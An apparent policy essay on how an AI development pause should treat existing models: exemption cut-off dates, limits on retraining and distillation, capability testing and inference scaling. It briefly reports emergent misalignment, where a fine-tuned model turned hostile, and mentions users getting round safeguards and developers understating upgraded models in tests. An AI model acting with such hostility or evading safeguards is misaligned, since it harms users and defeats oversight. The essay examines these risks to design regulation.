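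The US assault weapons ban of 1994 shows how a rush before the cut-off date can increase the stock that an exemption covers. The law banned the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns but let people keep and resell existing ones. Before it took effect, speculation pushed prices up and manufacturers increased production. The extra guns were exempt, and in the months after the ban prices fell back to the levels of earlier years. Criminal use still declined, at least for a while, possibly because collectors and dealers held much of the exempt stock.

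A rush can begin within days of an announcement. In 2016 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced she would treat new sales of AR-style rifles as illegal under the state's existing ban. Within five days sales of assault rifles had risen by 560%, or 1,349 guns. The announcement still worked in the long run, since sales in 2017 were about 65% lower than in comparable earlier periods.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a truck rush only adds trucks of a kind already on the road. An AI developer can make as many copies of a model as it likes later, so instead of stockpiling copies, it would use the notice period to get a better model into the exempt class. Longer notice therefore raises the highest capability that the law will permit for the whole pause.

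### How much six months' notice would exempt

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. If that rate continues, the best public model after *t* months of notice would have a horizon of roughly 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours.

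| Notice | Time horizon of the best exempt model | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 0.7 |
| 1 month | 33 hours | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 48 hours | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 272 hours | 6.8 |

Six months' notice would exempt models that can do about two weeks of skilled work at a time, compared with between three and four days for today's best. This assumes that developers continue at their usual pace; if they speed up, the exempt models would be able to do longer tasks.

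The time horizon's growth rate is more reliable than its starting value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the six-month figure between 77 and 97 hours. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Today's true figure could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, but it would still roughly triple during six months' notice. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people. If they did, the doubling time could also be wrong.

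Horizons on test tasks may also exaggerate what models do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, a notice period would add less to models' everyday usefulness than the table implies. I expect this is less comforting for cyberattacks, because an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't.

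Other evidence suggests that the table's figures are too low. METR's figures cover only public models, so they leave out the stronger ones in laboratories, which a broad stage test would also exempt. Progress may also speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates the pace at Anthropic has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Developers with a deadline would have a strong reason to use their best models to help build the last model they could get exempted.

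### Setting the date

The simplest way to prevent a rush is to make the cut-off the day of the announcement. Governments often do this with tax changes, so that people can't rearrange their affairs first. OpenAI's September pause showed that a company can stop at short notice.

A treaty is harder, because governments would probably negotiate publicly for months. They could still set the cut-off at the day talks opened. The cut-off, which decides which models are exempt, has to be early, but the obligations can begin much later. With a cut-off on 1 January and obligations from 1 July, companies would get six months to prepare, but a model released in March would not be exempt. The developer could sell it until July and would then have to take it out of use or apply for a review.

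The rule would only stop companies from selling the March model later, as many product rules do. Companies will call this retroactive, but it would not punish anyone for having already trained or sold the model. Customers who built something on it without knowing it might be withdrawn would have a stronger complaint, so developers should have to tell customers if a model came out after the proposed cut-off. Governments also need a formal step, such as introducing a government bill, that makes a proposed cut-off count. Otherwise, any legislator could hold back the industry just by suggesting a date.

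Drafters can weaken the incentive further by adding a ceiling, so that a model has to both predate the cut-off and fall below a stated level of risk. The models most worth rushing are the strongest, and a ceiling would exclude many of them. If the ceiling were just below OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, Astra would have needed a separate decision no matter how early OpenAI had released it. However, somebody would have to test the models, and companies' own ratings are a weak basis for a rule that decides whether they may sell their products.

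### Who should bear the cost of a new rule

Economists have long disagreed about whether governments should exempt existing products at all. Louis Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) makes the classic case against exemptions. Investors know that laws can change, just as demand can, and governments don't usually compensate them when demand falls. If investors expect relief from new laws, they will put too much money into things the law is likely to restrict. On this view, a generous exemption protects existing harmful investments and encourages new ones.

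This argument is stronger against some developers than others. A company that released a model in early 2023 had little reason to expect a pause, but one that trains a model in December 2026, after its own chief executive has called for slower development, has had ample warning.

Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) gives the main reason to exempt existing products anyway. Changing an existing product often costs more than building a new one correctly, so a requirement that is worthwhile for new products may not be worthwhile for old ones.

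Ignoring interest, upgrading an existing product is worthwhile if the harm prevented each year, multiplied by the number of years the product will stay in use, is greater than the cost of the upgrade. Suppose a pollution filter costs $60 million to add to an old power plant and prevents $10 million of harm a year. If the plant will close in four years, the filter would prevent only $40 million of harm, and the government should exempt the plant. If the plant will run for twelve, the filter would prevent $120 million, and the owner should install it. The government can easily make the wrong choice, because the exemption itself may persuade the owner to keep the plant open for twelve years instead of four.

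For AI models, C depends heavily on the requirement. A rule about what data developers may use in training would be very expensive to apply to an old model, because the developer might have to train it again. Monitoring costs about the same for an old model as for a new one, because the cost depends on how much people run the model. So old models should be exempt from the ban on creating models and from any rules about training, but not from rules about how companies run them.

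Liability gives a company some reason of its own to compare C with h × T, but too little for the largest risks, because a company can't pay damages that exceed what it is worth.

### Why exempt products last so long

Strict rules for new products can keep old ones in use. US emission standards made new cars more expensive, so some owners kept their older, dirtier cars for longer. Howard Gruenspecht's *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) estimated that total emissions of some pollutants could rise for several years as a result. Robert Stavins's *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that stricter rules for new equipment slow the replacement of old equipment, cost more than uniform rules and can make pollution worse for a time.

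Regulators also find it hard to predict how quickly exempt products will go out of use. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compares the EPA's assumptions about truck sales, scrappage, emission rates and use under its 2007 rules with what had happened by 2022. The agency had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. Old trucks may not account for all of that gap, because the comparison also covers how much people drove and how much each truck emitted.

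The best-known case is the exemption for existing power plants under New Source Review, a programme that Congress added to the US Clean Air Act in 1977. Anyone who builds a large plant needs a permit and must install modern pollution controls. The owner of an existing plant needs a permit only for changes that significantly increase emissions. Supporters expected old plants to wear out and close, but many owners replaced worn parts a few at a time and kept their plants running for decades.

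Much of the dispute since then has been over what counts as a modification. The statute covers any physical change, or change in how the owner operates the plant, that increases emissions, while the EPA's regulations exclude routine maintenance, repair and replacement. In 1999 the government sued seven utility companies for rebuilding old plants without permits and calling the work routine. In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the question with a rule that treated replacing equipment as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the unit's value. A federal appeals court struck down that rule in 2006 because Congress had written "any physical change" in the statute.

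Duke Energy rebuilt parts of its power plants' boilers so that they could run for more hours. It argued that emissions had not increased, because the plants emitted no more per hour than before. The EPA measured emissions per year, which would rise if the plants ran longer. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's reading of the rules that had required the hourly measure. An AI regulator would face the same argument from a company whose model is no more dangerous per task but does a hundred times as many tasks.

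The modification test also discouraged maintenance. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) found that factories subject to the programme made fewer modifications, with no sign that dirty ones closed sooner. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that power plants at greater risk of enforcement cut their capital spending, with little clear effect on emissions. An AI rule that ends the exemption after any change could likewise discourage developers from repairing a model, so the rule needs to define a modified model carefully.

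A pause would strengthen the effect that Gruenspecht described. The car owners he described could still buy a new car at a higher price, but during a pause nobody could buy a new model at any price. Developers normally retire models within a year or two because they have something better to sell. Model weights also don't wear out, so no owner will face a repair bill that makes replacement attractive. If an exemption has no end date, the models it covers could well stay in use until the pause ends.

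### Permanent exemption and later review

Two American laws show what happens to thousands of exempt products with and without a compulsory review.

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce, and they stayed on the market without any safety review. The EPA could restrict one only by showing that it posed an unreasonable risk and by choosing the least burdensome remedy. Over the next forty years it restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. It banned asbestos, supposedly one of the easier cases, in 1989, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later. In 2016 Congress required the agency to work through existing chemicals in order of priority, and in 2024 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the country.

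From 1938, manufacturers had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962 Congress also required proof of effectiveness, including for drugs that had come onto the market since 1938. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up expert panels, which began work in 1966 and judged each drug separately for each use on its label. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products under review effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided.

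Almost a third of the drugs that doctors had been prescribing failed the test. I doubt that AI models would fail at the same rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a product is acceptable because people have used it for years. The drug law differed from the chemicals law mainly in who had the burden of proof. A drug company had to show that its product worked, while the EPA had to show that a chemical was dangerous, often without the data to do so.

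The drug review took 22 years to reach those totals, and ineffective drugs generally stayed on sale while their cases were pending. A review of AI models could be much faster because there are far fewer of them, but the same delay could occur if a developer kept its exemption until the regulator reached a decision.

### Europe's rules for existing AI

The EU's AI Act does not pause development, but Article 111 sets transition rules for products that came before the Act, and these rules vary by product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended them in July, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the combined text.

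| Already in use | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Exempt with no end date unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
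| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |
| Prohibited practices | None | No exemption |

The rules for general-purpose models are the closest to what a pause would need. Developers of older models got two years to comply, and after that the age of the model makes no difference. The deadline for marking generated content was only four months, which would be far too short for a power plant but is realistic for software that a company can update centrally. Prohibited practices get no exemption. New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026 and apply to old systems too. A pause could use the same structure, with a short list of dangers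 that no exemption covers.

High-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, get the most generous treatment. The 2026 amendments make clear that a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations, provided the design stays the same. This makes sense for medical devices, since a factory has to build each one, but for an AI model, one sale the day before the cut-off could exempt a million copies sold a year later.

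The amendments also moved the cut-off by postponing the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Every system that reaches the market in those sixteen months can now join the exempt group. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU. The Act does not classify systems as high-risk by their capability, but METR's rate gives an idea of the scale of the problem. At that rate, the length of task that models can do would grow about 22-fold in sixteen months.

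### Conditions and expiry

An exemption for AI models should expire unless the regulator renews it. The developer should have to justify renewal by submitting a safety case, like the one OpenAI now wants for frontier training, and reporting anything that has gone wrong since the last review. During the interim exemption, the developer would have to register the model's hash, hand over its test results, monitor use and report serious incidents promptly. A developer that broke these conditions would lose the exemption early.

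The length of an exemption should depend on the model. Six months would give a regulator time to test the strongest hosted models and would limit the damage if the initial decision was wrong. Two years, as in the EU's rule for general-purpose models, seems reasonable for weaker models with a good record. The regulator could exempt the weakest models for the whole pause, since reviewing them may not be worth the trouble, but keep the power to reopen a case. An expiry date does little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

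Staggered expiry dates would keep the exemptions from all ending in the same week. They would also make it harder for the whole industry to demand an extension at once, which is a danger when millions of people use the products. If the regulator isn't ready, as happened in Europe, politicians will find it much easier to postpone a deadline than to switch off a popular model.

The clause should therefore specify what happens if a developer applies on time but the regulator decides late. If the exemption continues, the developer benefits from the delay, as happened with drugs. If it lapses, customers could lose a safe model because the regulator was short of staff. A reasonable compromise would let current customers keep using the model at their current level until the decision, but bar the developer from taking on new customers or connecting the model to new tools. The developer would then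 want a quick decision, and the risk would not grow much in the meantime.

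## Rules for changing an exempt model

If an exemption covers one exact set of weights, a model loses it after any retraining, even if the retraining only teaches the model to refuse a dangerous request. That would be unworkable in a long pause, because users keep finding ways around safeguards, and a developer that may not change its model can only leave the gap open or switch the model off. But if developers may make any change they like, they can keep training an exempt model until it is effectively a new one, much as power companies rebuilt old plants piece by piece under New Source Review.

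The rules have to let repairs through and stop upgrades. This is hard because developers use the same techniques for both.

### How much each kind of change can add

Large-scale reinforcement learning can add the most capability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a finished base model, V3, on problems whose answers a program could check. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt in AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later disclosed that this training took about 101,000 hours of chip time, less than 4% of the 2.79 million hours used for V3 itself.

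A model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning would probably gain less from the same amount. But developers now use far more of it. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4's reasoning with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale".

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can cost even less. DeepSeek fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its new reasoning model. The small model scored 72.6% on the same competition, compared with only 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to it instead. A distilled model rarely performs much better than its teacher, so during a pause, distillation would mostly spread capabilities that already exist. The danger is greater if the teacher is a stronger model that never qualified for an exemption.

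Ordinary fine-tuning usually adds less general ability, but it can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code.

Deliberate attempts to make a model dangerous have had mixed results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120B to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking before OpenAI released it. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology.

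Tools and surrounding software can make a model much more capable without changing its weights. Moonshot AI reported in November 2025 that its Kimi K2 Thinking model scored 23.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 44.9% when it could search the web and run code. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the same test from 40% to about 53%. Part of the gain comes from looking up facts and doing more computation per question, but an attacker can do both.

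Safety repairs should add no new abilities, and safety training sometimes makes a model slightly worse at other work. Many repairs, such as a better filter on dangerous requests, don't change the weights. Loosening a filter gives users access to abilities the model already had, so loosening a safeguard should count as a change.

Evidence from the models of 2023 already suggested that the compute a developer spends on a change is a poor guide to its effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique it reviews. For most techniques, it would have taken more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

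### A fixed limit on computing

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues limits training by the amount of computation used, because inspectors can measure that before training starts. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so a developer could not resume an old training run by claiming it was unfinished. No post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for training a new model. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many with open weights. They argue that governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications.

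The limit is less strict than it looks. The team puts V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek's chips worked as efficiently during reinforcement learning as they had before, the upgrade used about 1.1 × 10^23, which is almost exactly the limit. A slightly shorter run would have been legal and would probably have delivered most of the improvement. (The team's estimate for the finished R1, about 4 × 10^24, suggests that the later stages used more, though some of the difference is rounding.)

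Distillation would fall much further below the limit. By a standard approximation, training takes 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, processed in training. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the small model was trained on them twice, D was 16 billion. With 32 billion parameters, that comes to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the draft requires no permission for anything below 10^22.

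The limit also applies to each run separately. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 would use almost 10^24 in total. Each of those runs would need permission, so inspectors could refuse to approve the series, but a hundred runs just under 10^22 would need no permission. The draft defines a run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which might allow inspectors to treat a series as one run. Applying the limit to all the training a model has had since the cut-off date would be safer.

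The limit doesn't cover changes that leave the weights untouched, so it would not stop a developer from adding tools, but it could delay repairs. Because inspectors from both countries must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, an American company could need Chinese approval to repair an American model. The treaty's technical body can authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and other work its director considers safe, and a repair might qualify, but either country could veto the exception. Another version of the draft, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, counts 30 days without a reply as approval, although the inspectors can extend the period as often as they like.

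### A share of the original training

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become its provider and take on a developer's legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this only to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

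The Commission chose a proportion because a fixed limit would be stricter for larger models. Fine-tuning on a million documents takes ten times as much computing if the model has ten times as many parameters. This reasoning makes sense for repairs, but a third is a very large allowance. For DeepSeek-R1, it comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is thirteen times MIRI's limit on post-training and more than MIRI would allow for training a new model.

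| Training compute of the original model | One third of it | MIRI's post-training limit as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 | 33% |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 0.1% |

The two tests agree only for small models, and they were written for different purposes. Crossing the EU's threshold is legal but brings duties, mainly to document the change and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models these duties. The guidelines noted that few modifications would reach it in 2025.

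The more serious problem for a pause is that the test doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, before or after release. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), describes such work as "never a new model". This makes sense in the AI Act, because a developer's duties last as long as the model does, and a broad definition keeps the developer from escaping them. In a pause, the same definition would exempt anything a developer could build on its old base model, so the pause would ban new pre-training and very little else.

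The EU's method of counting would also understate distillation. Developers must count the computing used to generate private training data, including discarded examples, but not the computing used to train the teacher. The small DeepSeek model would therefore get most of its teacher's skill in mathematics while adding little to its counted computing.

### Why a fixed limit loosens

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit permits more. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a limit of L permits what would take L × g^t today. Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold yearly gain behind MIRI's research restrictions, but MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that more recent data suggest a much faster rate.

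The threefold figure comes from pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, later compared models released from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and estimated a gain of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year once post-training was included. He described this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. His estimate covers the fall in compute that later developers need to match a level others have already reached, and distillation makes that matching easier.

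| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^23 FLOP would be worth after a year | Time until it is worth 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 7 months |

A pause might slow these gains, particularly one that restricts research as MIRI's draft would. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft allows only techniques on an approved list, so a developer could not use a method discovered during the pause. But nobody would check smaller runs in advance. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

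A limit that falls on a fixed schedule would therefore sometimes fall too slowly. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approves it. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's thresholds, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

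Lowering the limit creates a different problem, because a better way to teach models mathematics doesn't much reduce the computing needed to repair a large model. After several cuts, a limit low enough to stop upgrades could also stop repairs to the largest models, which need them most. A proportional limit, such as a third of the computing used to train the original model, doesn't avoid this, because it is also a fixed amount. A regulator can use the amount of computing to decide which changes to review, but needs other grounds for refusing one.

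### Testing before and after

A capability test directly measures whether a change has increased a model's dangerous capabilities. An evaluator gives the original and changed models the same tasks, with the same tools and the same amount of computing power for each task, and compares the results. The tasks should cover the dangers that justify the pause, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Improvements in unrelated skills, such as Portuguese, needn't concern the regulator.

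MIRI objects that such a test comes only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. This is a strong argument against relying on capability tests for new models. It is weaker for a modest change to a model that evaluators already know well, but a developer should still need permission before a large training run as well as before release. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors can ask for copies of a model partway through training, and a regulator could do the same for upgrades.

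Small improvements are hard to detect. If a model solves about half of a set of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent tests is roughly the square root of 0.5/n. With 200 tasks, this is 5 percentage points, so a regulator could be reasonably confident only about a change of 10 points or more. Reliably distinguishing a 3-point change from chance would take about 2,100 tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks cancels out some of the random variation, but a developer could still make an improvement every month that was too small to detect.

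Evaluators should compare each version with the weights the developer registered on the cut-off date, not with last month's version. Twelve improvements of 3 points each would then show up as a 36-point gain, which they would notice.

Developers normally want their models to score well, but here they would have an incentive to make the new version look no better than the old one. They might give it poor instructions or leave out a useful tool. The evaluators should run the tests themselves and try hard to get the best performance from both versions, including by fine-tuning copies, as Wallace and colleagues did.

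Capability scores would also have missed the hostility that Betley and colleagues found in their fine-tuned model, which had not necessarily become more capable. The comparison needs to include behaviour: whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, follows instructions and stays within its permissions.

### What drug and device rules offer

US drug regulators have long had to decide which changes to an approved product need further review. The federal regulation *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR) requires a drug company to tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in its approval, beyond the variations the approval already allows. How and when the company must do so depends on the type of change.

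The FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* divides changes into major, moderate and minor. ProPharma's *How to File Post-Approval Changes to an NDA or ANDA* explains that a major change has a substantial potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. The company must wait for approval before it sells a drug with a major change. For some moderate changes, it must notify the FDA and wait 30 days, and for others it can go ahead as soon as the FDA receives the notice. The company lists minor changes in an annual report.

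The middle category is the most useful for AI. A drug company can add or strengthen a warning on a label without waiting for approval, since a delay could hurt patients. Under the eCFR's rules for biological products, the FDA can still order a company to stop distributing a product if it rejects a manufacturing change the company has already made. AI developers could repair safeguards on the same terms, and reversing a bad change to a hosted model would be far easier than retrieving vials from hospitals.

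A regulator could also approve changes to a model before the developer makes them, as the FDA does for medical devices that contain AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan has three parts: a description of each intended change, the method for making and testing it (including the results it must achieve), and an assessment of its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

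The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must keep its intended use. A significant change that is outside the plan or fails its tests will probably need a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, selling the device is generally unlawful, and the FDA can have the device seized.

Device law also guards against gradual drift. Manufacturers often get a device authorised by showing that it is equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device had a change plan, they must compare the new one with the version from before any planned changes. Testing against the registered weights follows the same principle. However, once the FDA clears an updated device in a later submission, that version can become the new baseline. A pause should probably not allow this, because developers could then raise the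 baseline a step at a time.

The limit on intended use is harder to apply to AI models. A device that checks for skin cancer has one purpose, while a general-purpose model has thousands. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European research organisation CERRE, describes the same difficulty in deciding when a modified AI system counts as high-risk, because the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. A plan for an AI model would have to list the abilities that mustn't increase, instead of the uses that must stay the same.

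### A tiered procedure

Under these rules, the regulator chooses how closely to review a change based on its type and the computing used, then decides the outcome based on tests.

| Tier | Changes | When the change can take effect | If the regulator doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Routine software updates; customers' fine-tunes under an approved plan | At once, with an entry in a log | No reply needed |
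| File and act | New or stricter filters; retraining below 10^22 FLOP that only strengthens safeguards | On filing, subject to reversal | The change stands |
| File and wait | Other retraining below 10^22 FLOP; minor additions to existing tools | After 30 days | The change goes ahead |
| Prior approval | Retraining above 10^22 FLOP; distillation from a stronger exempt model; powerful new tools; weaker safeguards | After written approval | The change is blocked |
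| Prohibited | Training on outputs of a stronger model with no exemption; retraining above 10^23 FLOP, except for repairs; any change that clearly increases a dangerous ability | Not during the pause | Not applicable |

The computing limits apply to the total used since the cut-off date. The regulator should count this total separately for each line of descent, so that a thousand customers who each fine-tune their own copy don't use up one another's allowance. It should also review the limits at least once a year. Since every tier requires the tests, a limit that has become too loose would do less damage than in a system that relied on computing alone.

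A developer would register the hash of each new version and keep the previous version in case it has to revert to it. For repairs that need prior approval, the regulator should have a short deadline, perhaps a week, and should assign the case to someone who already knows the model. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to put off large repairs.

### Three changes under the procedure

Suppose a user discovers wording that gets a public model to help with a cyberattack. The developer adds a filter within hours and files a notice. A week later it retrains the model on a few thousand examples of the attack so that it refuses without the filter. This takes far less than 10^22 FLOP, so the developer can again file a notice and make the change without waiting, and evaluators test the new version afterwards. If they find that the model has also become better at hacking, they order the developer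 to restore the old weights and keep the filter on. A developer that passed off an upgrade as a repair would gain only a few weeks' use of the better model, and its next notice would be examined much more closely.

Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes a hosted model to sort claims. With 70 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of data, this takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the amount that needs prior approval, so requiring the insurer to file anything would not be worth the time. The model's host should instead have a plan, approved in advance, to screen customers' data, automatically test each fine-tuned model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and refuse to serve any that fail. This puts the duty on the company that controls the weights. The European Commission also considers control of the weights when it decides who has modified a model.

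If the insurer downloads an open-weight model instead, no host can stop it from changing the model. The largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The procedure would have little practical effect on small changes to open-weight models, but it could still catch large ones, because they need more chips or take conspicuously long.

Finally, suppose a developer wants to repeat on its exempt model what DeepSeek did to V3. The EU's test would allow this because the original developer is doing the work, and even an outsider would use only about a ninth of its allowance. Under MIRI's draft, the run would be borderline, and a developer could make it legal by stopping slightly early. The third test, a comparison of the two versions, would show a gain of 55 percentage points in mathematics, and the regulator would have to find out whether the model had also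 improved at hacking and AI research.

Under the tiered procedure, the developer would have to apply before training began. It could offer to train only on harmless subjects, but the regulator should be sceptical. Reasoning learned from mathematics tends to carry over to code. If the regulator allowed a smaller run, evaluators would test copies of the model during training and stop the run once a dangerous ability had clearly risen above the registered baseline. Most upgrades of this kind would fail. Customers would lose some improvements, including in medicine and science, and pressure to approve upgrades would grow the longer the pause lasted.

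## Limiting how existing models are run

A developer that can't get an upgrade approved can still use more computing power to run the model it already has. This doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps its registered hash and its exemption. A pause therefore also needs rules on how much people may run an exempt model and for what purposes.

### How extra computing improves results

Inference scaling means getting better results from the same model by using more computation on each task. The simplest way is to let the model reason for longer. Each token a language model writes takes about two operations per parameter, so writing 50,000 tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as writing 500. Reasoning models use the extra tokens to break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try other approaches. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*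 (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), an ordinary model of similar scale would need about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model on certain science and mathematics tests.

An operator can also run a model on the same problem many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

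Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, such as by running a program's tests. Otherwise, the operator can take the most common answer. The model DeepSeek had trained to 71% on the AIME mathematics competition scored 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. But real attempts are not independent. A model that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time, and if it makes the same mistake in most attempts, the most common answer will be wrong.

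Many copies of a model can also divide a task. One might look for flaws in a program while another writes tests and a third checks the results. The Claude agents in Anthropic's safety experiment worked as a team. A team can finish sooner than a single copy and cover more of the problem, though the copies can also pass on one another's mistakes.

All these methods compete for the same chips. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if each copy of a model uses a hundred times as much computing per task, a given stock of chips can run only 1% as many copies. An operator who wants much more thorough answers therefore has to settle for fewer of them.

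### Where the gains level off

Ruiloba Portilla, who did his analysis on a fellowship at MIRI, collected published test results and compared models' scores on four benchmarks with the number of tokens they used. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the results into eight bands by token use and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

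On all four benchmarks, scores rose with token use and then flattened, as they did in every half-year of model releases examined. In most of those half-years, the run with the most tokens did not get the highest score.

Models trained with more compute also did better at any given token budget. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the test, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10^25 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. Both ratios are consistent with a 2023 estimate that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

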